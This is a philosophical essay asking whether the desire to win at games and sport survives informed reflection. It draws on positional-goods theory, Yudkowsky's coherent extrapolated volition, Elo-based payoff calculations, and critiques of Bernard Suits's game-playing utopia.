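# Competitive games and sport as a test of whether positional desires survive reflection

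## Positional desires, informed reflection and the question games raise

A positional desire is a desire to stand higher than somebody else. A club tennis player who wants to beat a friend on Saturday seems to have one. The two have played each other for years, and no prize or club ranking depends on the match. The player knows that one of them will lose, but this doesn't weaken the desire to win or make the player regret having it. The friend also wants to win, and would be annoyed to face an opponent who didn't.

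Other desires for rank survive reflection less well. Someone who wants a bigger house than the neighbours may feel rather foolish on realising that the present house would be fine if the neighbours' houses were smaller. Moral philosophers have often treated such desires as vices, and economists have blamed them for much wasted effort. But plenty of well-informed and thoughtful people want to win at games and are not embarrassed about it, which is an obvious difficulty for the natural guess that such people would give up all desires for rank.

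Some writers have proposed that powerful institutions, or AI systems, should pursue what people would want after reflection instead of what they want now. If anyone acts on such a proposal, which desires survive reflection will affect what those institutions or systems pursue.

### What makes a good or a desire positional

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), but never defined it precisely. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs the idea as a scarce good whose supply cannot grow, or can hardly grow, without a loss of quality. The limit can be physical, as with paintings by Old Masters, or social. For example, a leadership post is less attractive when several people share it, and a holiday spot is no longer undiscovered once enough travellers have found it.

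Economic growth brings most goods within reach of more people, but not Hirsch's goods. People compete for those through their rank in something else, usually income. If two houses are for sale in a district where everyone wants to live, they go to the two households able and willing to pay most. The household that comes third still gets neither house if all three double their incomes. Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, quotes Hirsch on the result: "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better."

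Philosophers mostly use a different definition, which Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift introduced in 2006. They call a good positional when its value to the person who has it depends on how much of it they have compared with others. Their standard case is education. A master's degree is less useful to an applicant when every other applicant has one too, even though the holder has learned just as much. Drissen borrows an older example from Marx, in which a small house satisfies its occupant until a palace goes up next door and makes it seem like a hut.

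The same object can be positional on both definitions for different reasons. Drissen's example is a house on the beach. For Hirsch, it is positional because nobody can make more beachfront, so the richest bidders get it. For Brighouse and Swift, it is positional to the extent that owning it is worth less when more of one's peers own one, or own a larger one. Most goods are only partly positional in this sense. A house also provides shelter, for example, regardless of what the neighbours own. Brighouse and Swift's definition is the relevant one for contests. Tennis matches are plentiful, but what a match offers the winner seems to depend on how the winner did against someone else.

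The economist Robert Frank gives a third definition, on which a good is positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with other goods of its kind. Tyssedal points out that this comparison need not involve anyone's rank. A pair of headphones can sound worse after an hour with a better pair, even to a listener who doesn't care what other people own.

All of these are definitions of goods, and a person can want a positional good without wanting to outrank anybody. Buyers have to outbid each other for access to the sea, but each may want only the water and the view. A positional desire is a desire to stand higher than others, so whether it is satisfied depends on where the others stand. One way to check whether a desire is positional is to hold fixed everything the person has and does, and vary only how other people fare. A runner who wants to cover ten kilometres in under forty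 minutes gets what she wants at 39:50, whatever her brother's time. If she wants to finish ahead of her brother, whether 39:50 is fast enough depends on his time.

Fredericks (2018), in *When Wanting the Best Is Bad*, describes a closely related idea, the exclusionary desire. This is a desire for something under a description such that, if the person gets it, nobody else logically can. Wanting the highest grade average in the class or an Olympic gold medal is exclusionary, unlike wanting a perfect grade average or a personal best. The description matters because two students can want the same mark in the same test, one to confirm that she understands the material and the other to outperform her classmates.

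Exclusionary and positional desires overlap heavily but are not quite the same. Wanting to be someone's only sexual partner, which is on Fredericks's list, means wanting to shut others out but not necessarily to rank above them. Conversely, a player who wants to finish in the top half of the club ladder has a positional desire that many other members can satisfy at the same time. The tennis player's wish to win on Saturday seems to be both exclusionary and positional.

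### Wanting something after reflection

A person reflectively endorses a desire if they still have it, and approve of having it, when they are fully informed and have thought carefully. A desire can fail this test by changing when the person learns more. Fredericks, a vegetarian, describes how her desire for an appetising dish changes when she learns that it contains meat. A desire can also persist and still fail, as when a smoker craves cigarettes but wishes they didn't.

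For the tennis player, full information would include how long the pleasure of winning lasts, what losing does to the friend, and where the taste for winning came from. Nobody can carry out this procedure completely, so any claim about which desires would survive it is an estimate. The evidence comes from argument and from observing what happens to people's desires when they learn some of the relevant facts.

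An idealized-values target is a goal for an AI or an institution that depends on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, rather than on what they want now. A small-scale example would be a sports council that funded the facilities residents would choose after learning all the costs and benefits, instead of the ones they ticked on a form.

The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as what a superintelligent AI should first set out to implement. In his opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision but does not help him, because he wanted the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for this kind of want, and he proposes that the AI work out the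 volition of humanity as a whole.

The conditions are that we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. Knowing more would correct mistakes like Fred's. Thinking faster would let a person find the better plan that would otherwise have taken another week of thought. The third condition is included because, as Yudkowsky puts it, "We may want things we don't want to want." In another example, Fred wants to kill a man out of hatred but sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If the extrapolation weakened his hatred, Fred would be horrified at his former plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Growing up together means that the AI should model how people would influence one another, not what each would decide alone.

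CEV also requires that the extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky allows that a strong and settled preference in a tenth of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one in sixty per cent, so this is not a majority vote. The LessWrong wiki's entry on CEV quotes his explanation that the AI should act only on the parts that cohere, and lists as one of the main problems that human values may not converge.

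### Why desires for rank are suspect

The case against wanting rank begins with the fact that rank is useful. Freiman (2013), in *Priority and position*, observes that people's standing relative to others in education and wealth may determine how they do in absolute terms, for instance in their job prospects or self-respect. Tyssedal imagines ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. All ten have a reason to get into the top three, and they would have it even if they didn't care about rank itself.

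The drive may have started in a similar way, over a much longer time. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, a forum post, infers that an intuitive concept of status did more for our ancestors' reproductive success than a concept of reproductive success would have. The post notes that people still recognise and pursue status, whether the markers are money, technical skill or military success. Fredericks is more cautious about the biology, allowing that exclusionary desires might once have been adaptive but no longer are, or might be by-products that never helped anyone.

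If people want rank only as a means, information could remove the desire, just as it leads Fred to drop his request for box A. Once they learned of another way to get the job or the partner, they would have no reason to want to stand higher than their neighbours. But a desire can outlast whatever first caused it. Tyssedal remarks that people plausibly want high status for its own sake as well as for its uses. Finding a better means to those uses would not remove the desire for status itself.

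No amount of wealth can satisfy everyone's desire to come first, though a rich enough society could house everyone who wants shelter. An AI or institution with the task of satisfying everybody's desires therefore could not satisfy positional ones. Hirsch called competition for position a zero-sum game. Drissen would call it "win-lose" instead, because one side's loss need not equal the other's gain, but somebody's desire goes unmet under either description.

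Fredericks objects to exclusionary desires on moral grounds. She argues that generous people like others to have good things, and that the more exclusionary desires a community contains, the more desires in it must go unsatisfied. In her view, a chess player's desire to win is functionally equivalent to a desire that the opponent lose, even if common sense finds only the second ungenerous. She concludes that people should try to have fewer exclusionary desires where they can do so without giving up something equally important.

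An older complaint is that relative standing is not a real good, so anyone who cares about it is making a mistake. Protasi, in *The Things We Envy*, finds this view in Kant, who described envy as distress at other people's well-being even when it takes nothing away from one's own. She contrasts him with the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who hold that envy can be a fitting response because relative position is a deep and wide human concern shaped by evolution. She goes further than they do and argues that much of what is good in human life depends on rankings, whether or not people make them explicit. A critic might take the evolutionary history of the desire for rank as a sign that the desire is a leftover, whereas D'Arms and Jacobson use that history to defend it.

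Brighouse and Swift are also uneasy, though their concern is justice. Brighouse, blogging as Harry (2004), posted the abstract of their joint paper in *More on Positional Goods*. According to the abstract, the motives that force a society to choose between fairness and the overall well-being of its worst-off members are especially problematic when the goods at stake are positional.

### The argument from games

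Many of these complaints have less grip on the tennis match. Nobody's job or income depends on it, and the friend who may lose on Saturday has agreed to play and would be sorry if the match were off. If any desire for rank can survive reflection, one would expect to find it somewhere around here. The argument that it does survive goes like this:

1. Informed people would still choose competitive games.
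2. Playing competitive games involves wanting to win.
3. Wanting to win is a positional desire.
4. So some positional desires survive informed reflection.
5. An AI or institution guided by people's idealized values should protect the desires that survive.

The opening claim is about what people would choose if they knew enough and had thought enough, so football's current popularity does not establish it. Showing that informed people would still climb mountains or play patience would not be enough either, because those activities have no opponent. The claim's most ambitious defender is the philosopher Bernard Suits, who argued that life in utopia would consist of playing games.

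In the claim about wanting to win, "involves" has to mean more than "usually goes along with". The thought is that someone who doesn't care at all about winning on Saturday, and doesn't try to win, is hitting a ball about rather than really playing a match. Fredericks disagrees and thinks athletes can be motivated solely by fun, a personal best, or a fixed standard that doesn't refer to a competitor. She thinks sport could continue with these motives, though somewhat changed.

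A player who wants to win may want it for different reasons. They may want to rank above the friend they are playing. They may also want to play well, with the score as the most convenient measure, or to have the kind of afternoon that only happens when both players are trying. The desire to win is positional only if rank is part of what the player wants, and not just a sign of it or a route to it.

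Concluding from there that some positional desires survive reflection also assumes that people who endorse an activity endorse the desires that go with it. They may not: parents can be wholeheartedly glad to be raising a child and still disapprove of their own temper at three in the morning. The conclusion also covers only some positional desires, so it could be true of the tennis player and false of the person with the house.

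The last claim differs from the others because it concerns what an AI or an institution ought to do. To "protect" contests might mean only leaving them alone, or it might mean working to keep them available. Protecting them also has to fit with whatever else the target requires, which for CEV includes agreement. The tennis player and the friend both want the match but want opposite results, so whether they count as agreeing depends largely on which of those two facts the extrapolation uses.

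## What is relative about winning

To win on Saturday, the tennis player has to take more sets than the friend, so winning is relative by definition. However well or badly they both play, one will win and the other will lose. But both players get the exercise, the long rallies and the company whoever wins, so not everything they get out of the match is relative. People who call contests "zero-sum" tend to confuse the result of a match with its value.

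### Win-lose without zero-sum

A game is zero-sum when one side loses exactly as much as the other gains. This fits Hirsch's scarce goods fairly well, since a beach plot that goes to one household can't go to another. Drissen argues that it doesn't fit positional goods under Brighouse and Swift's definition, which concerns what a good is worth to the person who has it.

Drissen's main example is a political party with a vacancy for leader and two candidates, Ana and Ben. Ana has wanted the job all her life, while Ben would only quite like it, so Ana gains more by winning than Ben loses. The sum would be zero only if both wanted the job equally, which would be a coincidence. Drissen reaches the same conclusion if "value" means real advantages, such as power or access to jobs, whether or not people care about them. When rich households compete for ever-bigger houses, the winners gain a little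 prestige, but rising prices may force poorer households out of the neighbourhood. One party's gain of 5 can go with another's loss of 1 or 10. Somebody still has to lose for somebody else to gain, which is why she uses the term "win-lose".

A defender of the zero-sum label could reply that Drissen is counting the wrong things. Jobs and houses bring many benefits, but perhaps the total status that comes with them is fixed, so that whatever Ana gains, Ben loses, however much each of them values it. Drissen allows that this may be true of status on its own. But that result requires leaving out everyone except the direct rivals, assuming that they value status equally, and ignoring whatever the status lets them do. In practice, people have status because of a job, a house or a car, and they care about the competition because of concrete things like making decisions in parliament. Once those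 are counted, the gains and losses are unequal again.

The winner of a friendly tennis match gets no power or house, so much less is at stake besides position. Games may be about as close as real life comes to purely positional competition. But Drissen's point about unequal caring still applies. If one player shrugs off defeats and the other sulks for days, their feelings won't balance out even if each wins once.

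Whether a competition is good depends partly on how much each competitor gains or loses. Utilitarians, who care only about total well-being, would have to be indifferent to any competition that really was zero-sum. Drissen also considers someone who gives double weight to the worse-off party. That person would object if a well-off competitor gained 5 and a badly-off one lost 5, but not if the loss were only 1.

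The win-lose description also applies only when comparing the possible results of a contest. One player can win a match only if the other loses, but both may be better off than if they had not played.

### Four things a competitor can want

Someone who says "I want to win" may want to win this match, to perform well by a standard that doesn't depend on the opponent, or to see the other side lose. They may also want to be the best in a reference group, meaning the competitors against whom they measure their rank, such as those in their club or county. One tennis match could satisfy all four desires, so looking at other activities helps to tell them apart.

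In a race with eight runners, a woman can run her best time ever and finish sixth. She can also win because the fastest runner in the club has a cold, while knowing that she isn't the fastest herself. If she wants her brother to lose, she can come seventh and still get what she wants, as long as he doesn't come first.

Wanting to win differs from wanting the opponent to lose, although the two are harder to tell apart when there are only two competitors and no draws, and Fredericks equates them. Suppose two friends play each other on Saturday, and one of them loses to somebody else on Sunday. The other will be pleased to hear it if she wants her friend to lose, but has no reason to be pleased if she only wanted to win on Saturday.

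Whether someone fulfils a desire to be the best depends on who else is in the group. The second-best player in a club becomes the best if the best one moves away, without winning another match. Chess ratings are also relative. Elo (1978) wrote in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* that chess performances "permit of no absolute method of evaluation", so his rating system compares players only with one another. If everyone improves by the same amount, nobody's rating has to change.

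Something like this may have happened after a much stronger free chess program came out in September 2020. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) reports that the share of drawn games rose from about 24 to 28 per cent, and that players at a given rating began to get results like those higher-rated players had got before. The median rating hardly changed. The study had no data on moves or on who used the program, so the cause is inferred. But if most players did improve, the change satisfied those who wanted to play better chess without helping most of those who wanted to overtake their rivals.

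Golf against par involves no rival. Par is the number of strokes an expert should need. A golfer playing alone can beat it, and everybody else on the course that day can beat it too. Par does involve a comparison, since it depends on what experts can do, but it stays fixed while the golfer is playing.

People also say they have "won" at solitaire, but they mean only that they completed the game, and nobody has lost. Mountaineering is usually similar, because reaching a summit doesn't stop others from reaching it. Wanting to make the first ascent of a mountain is different, since only one party can do that.

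Judges rank figure skaters, but a skater can care about technical merit and artistry without caring about rank. Suits came to think that figure skating is a contest but not a game, much like a piano competition. Hurka (2015), in *On Judged Sports*, argues that it is both a game and an aesthetic performance, in which skaters try to produce something beautiful while meeting requirements, such as difficult jumps, that make this harder. The traditional scoring gave separate marks for technical merit and artistic impression, and skaters can display both qualities at the exhibition after the Olympics, where there is nothing to win.

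Wanting to win can still lead to different choices from wanting to skate well. Going into the last part of the men's event at the 1988 Winter Olympics, Brian Orser was leading Brian Boitano. His programme included two triple axels, and landing both would have secured the gold medal. He replaced the second with an easier double axel because he thought this would still be enough to win, and he came second. His reason for the change applies only to someone who is trying to win. Other competitors make the opposite choice. Hurka mentions Brazilian football teams that kept to an attacking style even though it somewhat lowered their chances of winning.

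*The Contest Paradox* (2024) argues that the aim built into a game is a type of win, such as winning beautifully or fairly, and rejects the idea that competitors like these have a second aim alongside winning. This may well be closer to how players experience a match. But a team that plays beautifully and loses has not won beautifully, so part of the aim is still relative.

### Tests and contests

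A competitor can have both an absolute and a relative aim because a contest includes a task that a person could also do alone. Kretchmar (1975), in *From test to contest*, calls this a test, meaning a task that a person might or might not manage. A baker can tell that a pie has gone wrong without losing a baking competition. A climber who aims to reach the top of a mountain, but gets halfway up on one attempt and three-quarters of the way on the next, has failed both times.

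The outcome of a test has to be uncertain. Kretchmar thinks that if the last half-mile to the summit is easy, the climber's test ends half a mile from the top and the rest is exercise. An easy mountain can become a test again if the climber tries to climb it in four hours.

A test becomes a contest when someone else faces the same test and each person then commits to doing better than the other. A runner can't claim to have won a race to the shop if the other person drove there or went somewhere else. Kretchmar thinks that even two golfers on the same course may face different tests. A 225-yard shot that has to curve from left to right is a challenge for an expert, but a beginner can't do it. Someone who is playing for their health, or to be outdoors, may not have committed to doing better than the other player, in which case the two don't really share a contest.

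Kretchmar points out that opponents are trying to do the same thing. Both sides in a football match want to score, and each wants to do it more often than the other. In a contest, neither side can work out from the test alone how well it needs to do. Unlike a climber, who knows where the summit is, a contestant has to keep watching the opponent, because a performance that would beat one person may lose to another.

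Competitors don't always think about the contest. The tennis champion Billie Jean King described being so absorbed in the ball, which never crossed the net in the same way twice, that she forgot her opponent was a rival. Kretchmar says that the opponent was then giving her a very rich test, whether or not the two were also in a contest. But in tennis, unlike golf, the test comes largely from the opponent's efforts. A friend who kept hitting the ball straight back to King would have given her a poorer test. So even a player who cares only about the test may need an opponent who is trying to win.

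Kretchmar (2019) suggests in *Why a Focus on Sporting Tests Would Reveal an Alternate Story* that if historians concentrated on tests instead of contests, war would probably no longer be the best analogue for sport. Hunting might be a better one.

### When a match is worth playing

A match can leave two players better off between them even though only one can win. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each player gets 5 from playing, whatever the result. The winner gets another 3 and the loser gets 3 less, so they end up with 8 and 2. If they don't play, each will do something else worth 4. The gain and loss of 3 cancel out, so the match is worth 10 to the two of them together, which is 2 more than the alternative.

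A game theorist might object that this match is still zero-sum in the sense that matters for strategy. *zero sum is a misnomer* gives the example of a game of heads and tails in which the scores always add up to 1. Subtracting a half from every score makes the total zero without changing the game. Subtracting 5 from each tennis player's payoffs would likewise turn 8 and 2 into plus 3 and minus 3. But the alternative to playing would then be worth minus 1 to each of them, so they would still be better off, on the whole, playing. Although their interests are opposed during the match, they are partly shared when the players decide whether to book the court.

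There is a similar division in the philosophy of sport. *De-emphasizing Competition* contrasts a "zero-sum" view, that the central purpose of competitive sport is to establish winners and losers, with a "mutualist" view, that its central purpose is excellence. According to *The compatibility of zero-sum logic and mutualism in sport* (2018), athletes can wholeheartedly pursue both a clear-cut victory and shared benefits at the same time. The numbers above are consistent with that, since the players compete for the 3 and both get the 5.

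A good total doesn't guarantee that both players should want the match. If a player's chance of winning is p, their expected payoff is:

5 + 3p − 3(1 − p) = 2 + 6p

With an even chance, each player expects 5, which is better than the alternative of 4. A player with a 10 per cent chance expects only 2.6 and should decline. The stronger opponent expects 7.4 and will be keen to play. The total is still 10. The break-even chance is one third, because 2 + 6p equals 4 when p is one third.

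Elo's system gives an idea of how large a difference in strength this is. If the opponent's rating is D points higher, the weaker player's expected score is:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

If we ignore draws, the expected score is the chance of winning. It equals one third when 10^(D/400) is 2, which makes D about 120 points. The international chess federation's official conversion table (FIDE, 2023) agrees closely, giving the weaker player 0.34 for a gap of 114 to 121 points and 0.33 for a gap of 122 to 129. On the formula, a 10 per cent chance corresponds to a gap of about 380 points. Elo thought a tournament worked well when all the players fell within a class 200 points wide, since the weakest on a good day would play about as well as the strongest on a bad one. With these payoffs, though, the weakest player in such a class would expect only about 3.4 against the strongest and would do better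 to stay at home.

Draws would make no difference to the calculation if both players valued a draw at 5, halfway between losing and winning, because Elo's formula counts a draw as half a win. They would matter if players found draws dull. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) reports that draws are nearly inevitable at the highest ratings in correspondence chess, so finding them dull could decide whether a game there was worth playing.

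Other changes to the numbers can reverse the result. If losing lowered a player's payoff by 6 instead of 3, the match would be worth only 7 in total, and even equally good players should stay at home. Equally good players should also stay at home if each has something else to do that is worth more than 5. If each player instead paid for coaching that they didn't enjoy, their chances might remain even while their expected payoffs fell by 1.5 to 3.5, as in Hirsch's crowd, where everyone stands on tiptoe and no one sees better.

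Raising the stakes narrows the rating gap at which the weaker player can still break even. If the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10, the match is still worth 10 in total, but a player now needs a 45 per cent chance of winning to break even, which allows a gap of only about 35 points. Elite sport may be more like this. *The value basis of competitive sports* (Hu, Aramaki and colleagues, 2025) describes elite athletes as facing all-or-nothing contests.

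The players can also change the numbers. A stronger player who badly wants a game could accept a handicap, or buy the weaker player a lunch that is worth 1.5 to them, so that they would expect 4.1 and might agree to play. Or each could look for an opponent of their own standard. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks this kind of matching helps competitors do each other good.

The least realistic assumption is probably that playing is always worth 5. A very one-sided match may bore both players, and a match in which neither cares about the score may hardly be worth playing. If the two friends stopped caring who won, neither would be worse off for losing. But if the pleasure of playing then fell from 5 to 3, they would both be better off doing something else.

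## Suits's argument that life in utopia would consist of games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits asked what people would do if there were nothing they had to do, and answered that they would play games. If he was right, games are more than a break from necessary work, because people would still choose to play them when no such work remained.

The book is a comic dialogue in the manner of Plato. Its hero is the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who enjoys himself all summer, stores no food and starves in the winter. Suits sides with him against the hard-working ants. To defend him, Suits first has to explain what a game is, which takes up most of the book.

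### What counts as playing a game

Ludwig Wittgenstein used games as his main example of things that share no single feature, only overlapping similarities like those among relatives. Suits thought Wittgenstein had not looked hard enough, and defined playing a game, in short, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

Golf has every part of the full definition. A golfer wants a ball to be in a hole, a result that someone who had never heard of golf could understand and bring about. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from *ludus*, the Latin for game. The easiest way to achieve it would be to carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. Golf's constitutive rules forbid that and other efficient methods, so the golfer has to hit the ball with clubs and play it from wherever it lands. Getting the ball into the hole by these permitted means is the lusory goal. Within the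 rules, golfers still try to be efficient by using as few strokes as possible.

The remaining part is the lusory attitude. Golfers accept the rules because there would be no golf without them. A farmer who harvests a field by hand also reaches his goal more slowly than he would with a machine. But Hurka and Tasioulas point out in *Games and the Good* that a farmer who can't afford a harvester and would much rather have one isn't playing a game. A richer neighbour who left a harvester in the barn for the sake of bringing in the wheat by hand would be playing one.

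People who accept a game's rules in order to play it can have different reasons for wanting to play. Hurka, who wrote the half of the paper that deals with Suits, imagines a professional golfer who cares only about money. This golfer still accepts the rules in order to play golf, so he is playing a game. But Suits separately defines play as doing something for its own sake, and work as doing something for the sake of something else. The professional is therefore working while he plays golf. People in Suits's utopia have no use for prize money, so they play golf for its own sake.

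Suits distinguishes people who fully play a game from cheats, who pursue the goal but ignore the rules, and triflers, who keep the rules but ignore the goal. A chess player who makes legal moves to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern is a trifler. On this account, so is a tennis player who doesn't try to win, which supports the claim that playing a contest involves trying to win. But the definition of a game covers much more than contests. Suits counts Edmund Hillary's ascent of Everest as a game because Hillary would have refused a helicopter ride to the summit, even though the climb didn't require anyone to lose.

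### A world with nothing left to do

Suits thinks that work can't justify itself. Prudent people, in his view, give up a good thing such as leisure only when they must to get something better, such as survival. They also try to reduce the number of these sacrifices, ideally to zero. So the ideal of prudence, like that of preventive medicine, is "its own extinction", as Suits puts it in a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reprints.

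Suits then supposes that prudence has succeeded completely. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines supply every material good.
2. Nobody has any personal or social troubles.
3. Nobody therefore needs to do anything as a means to something else.
4. The only thing still worth doing is playing games.
5. So the ideal life consists of playing games.

*Homo Ludens* (Kontos, 1981), a review of the book, describes Suits's utopia in detail. The machines run on telepathy, so nobody has to look after them, and people can have yachts, diamonds and trips around the world whenever they like. Suits then removes familiar activities one by one. There is no government because nobody has to compete for goods. Nobody can do a good deed because nobody is ever in trouble. There is no art because it depends on hopes, fears and sorrows that people no longer have. Inquiry stops because people already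 know everything. The Grasshopper suspects that even sex would lose most of its value, since he regards it as a product of civilisation.

Games are different because their obstacles are there on purpose. A machine that put every golf ball straight into its hole would not help a golfer. Suits concludes that games would keep enough effort in people's lives to make them worth living.

### The carpenter and the scientist

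Skepticus, one of the Grasshopper's two disciples, objects that scientists value the search for truth at least as much as the truths they find. He calls this the Alexandrian condition, after Alexander the Great, who despaired when he had no more worlds to conquer. If people value inquiry or building for its own sake, there seems to be no reason for utopia to lack them.

The Grasshopper agrees, and gives two examples. John Striver spends ten years travelling the world and lying in the sun, as newcomers to utopia do, and then grows bored. He decides to take up carpentry and build a house, although he could have one instantly by wishing for it. William Seeker also grows bored, and starts work on a scientific problem. The computers already hold the solution, but he doesn't look it up. The Grasshopper compares him to someone who does today's crossword despite knowing the answers will be in tomorrow's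 paper.

Both men fit Suits's definition. Striver wants there to be a house, but he refuses to get it by wishing because that would leave him no carpentry to do. Building houses was work when people needed houses, but for him it is a game. The Grasshopper thinks every trade that survived in utopia would be a sport, much as felling trees is a job in the forest but a contest at the woodcutters' annual picnic. Even Alexander, after conquering the world, could have given it back and started again, as chess players set up the pieces for another game.

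Kontos finds the comparison with chess absurd. He argues that a second conquest of the world would be an anticlimax and that climbing Everest lost its meaning once Hillary had done it. Many people have climbed Everest since then, which suggests that it still means something to them. But some achievements can happen only once, and no machine could make anyone else the first to climb Everest.

Suits's assumptions about love change once games return to his utopia. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, quotes a passage in which love and friendship, if they could exist at all in a utopia without striving, would take "extremely attenuated forms". Such a utopia also lacks the moral, artistic and intellectual achievements for which people now win approval. Once people have games to play, they can admire one another and share things again, so love and friendship return. The joy of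 victory and the bitterness of defeat give artists material, and morality may return as sportsmanship.

Suits assumes that love depends on having something to admire or share, and that only striving can provide it. Parents' love for their newborns is a fairly obvious counterexample. If parents would still love their children in a utopia where nobody strove for anything, spending time with them would be worth doing, and it isn't a game.

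### What the machines cannot supply

Nobody could build the machines, but a thought experiment doesn't require that. Even if they existed, they couldn't satisfy everyone's desire to come first, and neither could economic growth.

If people in utopia desire rank, many of them will be disappointed, and they will still have reasons to do things as a means to it. Striver might build his house because the neighbours look up to carpenters. If they don't desire rank, it must be because Suits has counted that desire among the personal troubles that utopia has cured. His argument then can't show that the desire would survive reflection, since he left it out at the start. The desire might come back along with the games, as the talk of victory and defeat suggests, but Suits would need a further argument to show people would welcome it.

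Kontos raises a related objection, that the newcomers arrive with the cravings of tycoons like Getty and Onassis, and the machines satisfy those cravings without changing what anyone values. Kontos also thinks that Suits removed human company by removing every problem people have with one another, and that this helps explain why Striver and Seeker both turn to solitary work.

### Boredom as a remaining need

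Striver takes up carpentry because he is bored. Kretchmar (2008, quoted in Yorke) says that *The Grasshopper* is fundamentally about boredom and how to cope with it. If so, people in utopia still need something, and games are a means of getting it. Suits's later work supports this reading. He wrote in 1984 that people with nothing to do would die or go mad from boredom. In his posthumous sequel, *Return of the Grasshopper* (2022), he proposes "occupational methadone" for people who miss their jobs. They would act out their old work until they were ready for better games.

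Taken literally, this refutes the premise that nobody needs to do anything as a means. It may not weaken the rest of the argument much, though, because the need to relieve boredom is unusual. Bread relieves hunger even if the eater has no interest in bread, but a game relieves boredom only if the player becomes interested in it. So even people who took up golf purely to escape boredom would have to start caring about golf for it to work.

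A bigger problem for Suits is that games aren't the only cure. Yorke suggests that people could learn to be at peace with having nothing to do, a state he calls positive boredom. They might even take a pill. Suits can hardly call such a pill impossible, because he has already given his utopians cures for every psychological problem. Yorke answers on Suits's behalf that games give people projects, which neither the pill nor peace of mind would do. But someone who had reached that peace of mind might not miss having projects.

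Yorke also considers whether the games of utopia would be games at all. People there are born into a life of games and seem to have no alternative, so their attempts to overcome obstacles are not voluntary and the obstacles are not unnecessary. By Suits's own definition, that looks more like work. The problem is worse in the sequel, where Suits condemns spoilsports, who refuse to play, as "lusory murderers" and ranks them below cheats. Yorke's solution is that people in utopia can choose to stop using the machines, and would then have plenty of real work to do.

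A simpler answer is that the obstacles in golf are unnecessary for getting a ball into a hole, even if the golfer badly needs the prize money or something to fill the day. If Hurka's professional is playing a game, then so is a golfer who plays to keep boredom away. It would be different if somebody forced Striver to build houses by hand, but nobody does.

### Whether games are all that is left

The philosopher Andrew Holowchak accused Suits of stipulating his conclusion instead of establishing it. Some of Suits's own remarks leave him open to this criticism. In one that Yorke quotes, he says that his utopia is "logically inevitable" rather than "ideally desirable". He reasons that people work so that they won't have to work, so given infinite time they will finish, and by definition only games will be left. Yet Suits also calls utopia "the ideal of existence". Inevitability alone would not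 make it ideal, since old age is inevitable for anyone who lives long enough and few people would call it ideal.

Holowchak's charge seems right about Striver. On Suits's definition, anyone who does by hand what a machine would do at once, and does it for the sake of doing it, is playing a game. This makes carpentry in utopia a game, but it doesn't establish whether anybody would take it up or whether it would be the best thing they could do. Listening to a symphony, lying in the sun and talking to a friend aren't games, because they have no result for a machine to deliver. Suits could reply that people would tire of these after ten years, as Striver did of travelling, but this is a guess, and many people tire of games such as golf sooner than that.

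In the 2026 reassessment *Utopia, “Game-Playing,” and Formalism*, Antunes traces the trouble to Suits's formalism, the view that an activity's rules and structure settle whether it is a game. Antunes grants that the definition has been influential but thinks its formalist basis may limit how far the utopia applies to different kinds of society. Suppose villagers have always built each other's houses. If they carry on after the machines arrive, they may fully meet Suits's definition, but they might say they are helping a neighbour and be baffled to hear it called a sport.

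The Grasshopper himself weakens the claim a little, saying that games need not be the only occupation in utopia but that utopia could not do without them. Lopez Frias and Gimeno Monfort (2019), in *Utopia and the meaning of life*, offer a gentler reading still, treating utopia as a device for arguing that people should live by looking for challenges to overcome for their own sake. On that reading, the advice no longer depends on games being the only thing left to do, so it hardly matters whether listening to a symphony is a game.

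Other philosophers accept that games are worth playing but deny that they are enough. Shelly Kagan, whom Yorke quotes, calls game-playing "not a rich enough diet" for a worthwhile life in utopia. Hurka regards it as one of many goods of comparable value.

### The good of meeting a real need

Hurka also has a more specific objection, and credits Kagan with defending it. Games have trivial ends, since nobody is better off because a ball is in a hole. Hurka thinks that playing a good game is still valuable, because it is difficult. But he compares two equally difficult activities, one of which frees a nation from oppression while the other wins a chess tournament. The first has better results, and Hurka argues that it is also better as an activity, because its success does some good. In his view, this is why Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than Garry Kasparov.

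In utopia, someone could still do everything a doctor does today. But if pushing a button would have cured the patient anyway, the doctor would miss out on the good of really curing someone. A farmer would likewise miss out on the good of really feeding people. The same is true of Striver when he builds a house, since anyone who wants a house already has one.

Hurka doesn't want people to be ill so that doctors can be useful, a wish that a defender of Suits might call perverse. He compares the case to G. E. Moore's point that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain, even though such compassion is a great good. He also allows that utopia might be better on balance than any world in which people can be useful in the way doctors are.

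The objection undermines the inference from what people would do in utopia to what the ideal life consists of, without giving anyone a reason to turn utopia down. Playing games may be the best activity there only because there are no longer sick people to cure or hungry people to feed. Similarly, a footballer who wins every award in a league that the best players have left hasn't shown that he is better than they are.

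### Games that nobody has played yet

The Grasshopper urges people to start inventing the games that utopia will need, "sports and games unthought of today" that will take as much energy to master as people now spend coping with scarcity. But he also describes the games we already have as clues to the future.

Yorke thinks Suits faces a dilemma. If utopia's games are like ours, they won't be enough to keep people going through an endless life with nothing else to do. If they are very unlike ours, we can't know what they are, because they belong to a culture in which nobody has ever needed anything. We then can't design them and have no good reason to believe that playing them is the ideal of existence.

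A reply published in 2024 argues that people already play games of the right kind. Suits calls a game open if it has no goal whose achievement ends the game. For example, when two people try to keep a table-tennis rally going, nothing they do would count as finishing. Make-believe is often similar, because each child's move gives the others something to respond to. According to the reply, such games are familiar enough for us to understand and could also hold the interest of people who lived forever. Players could keep working out new rules as part of the game.

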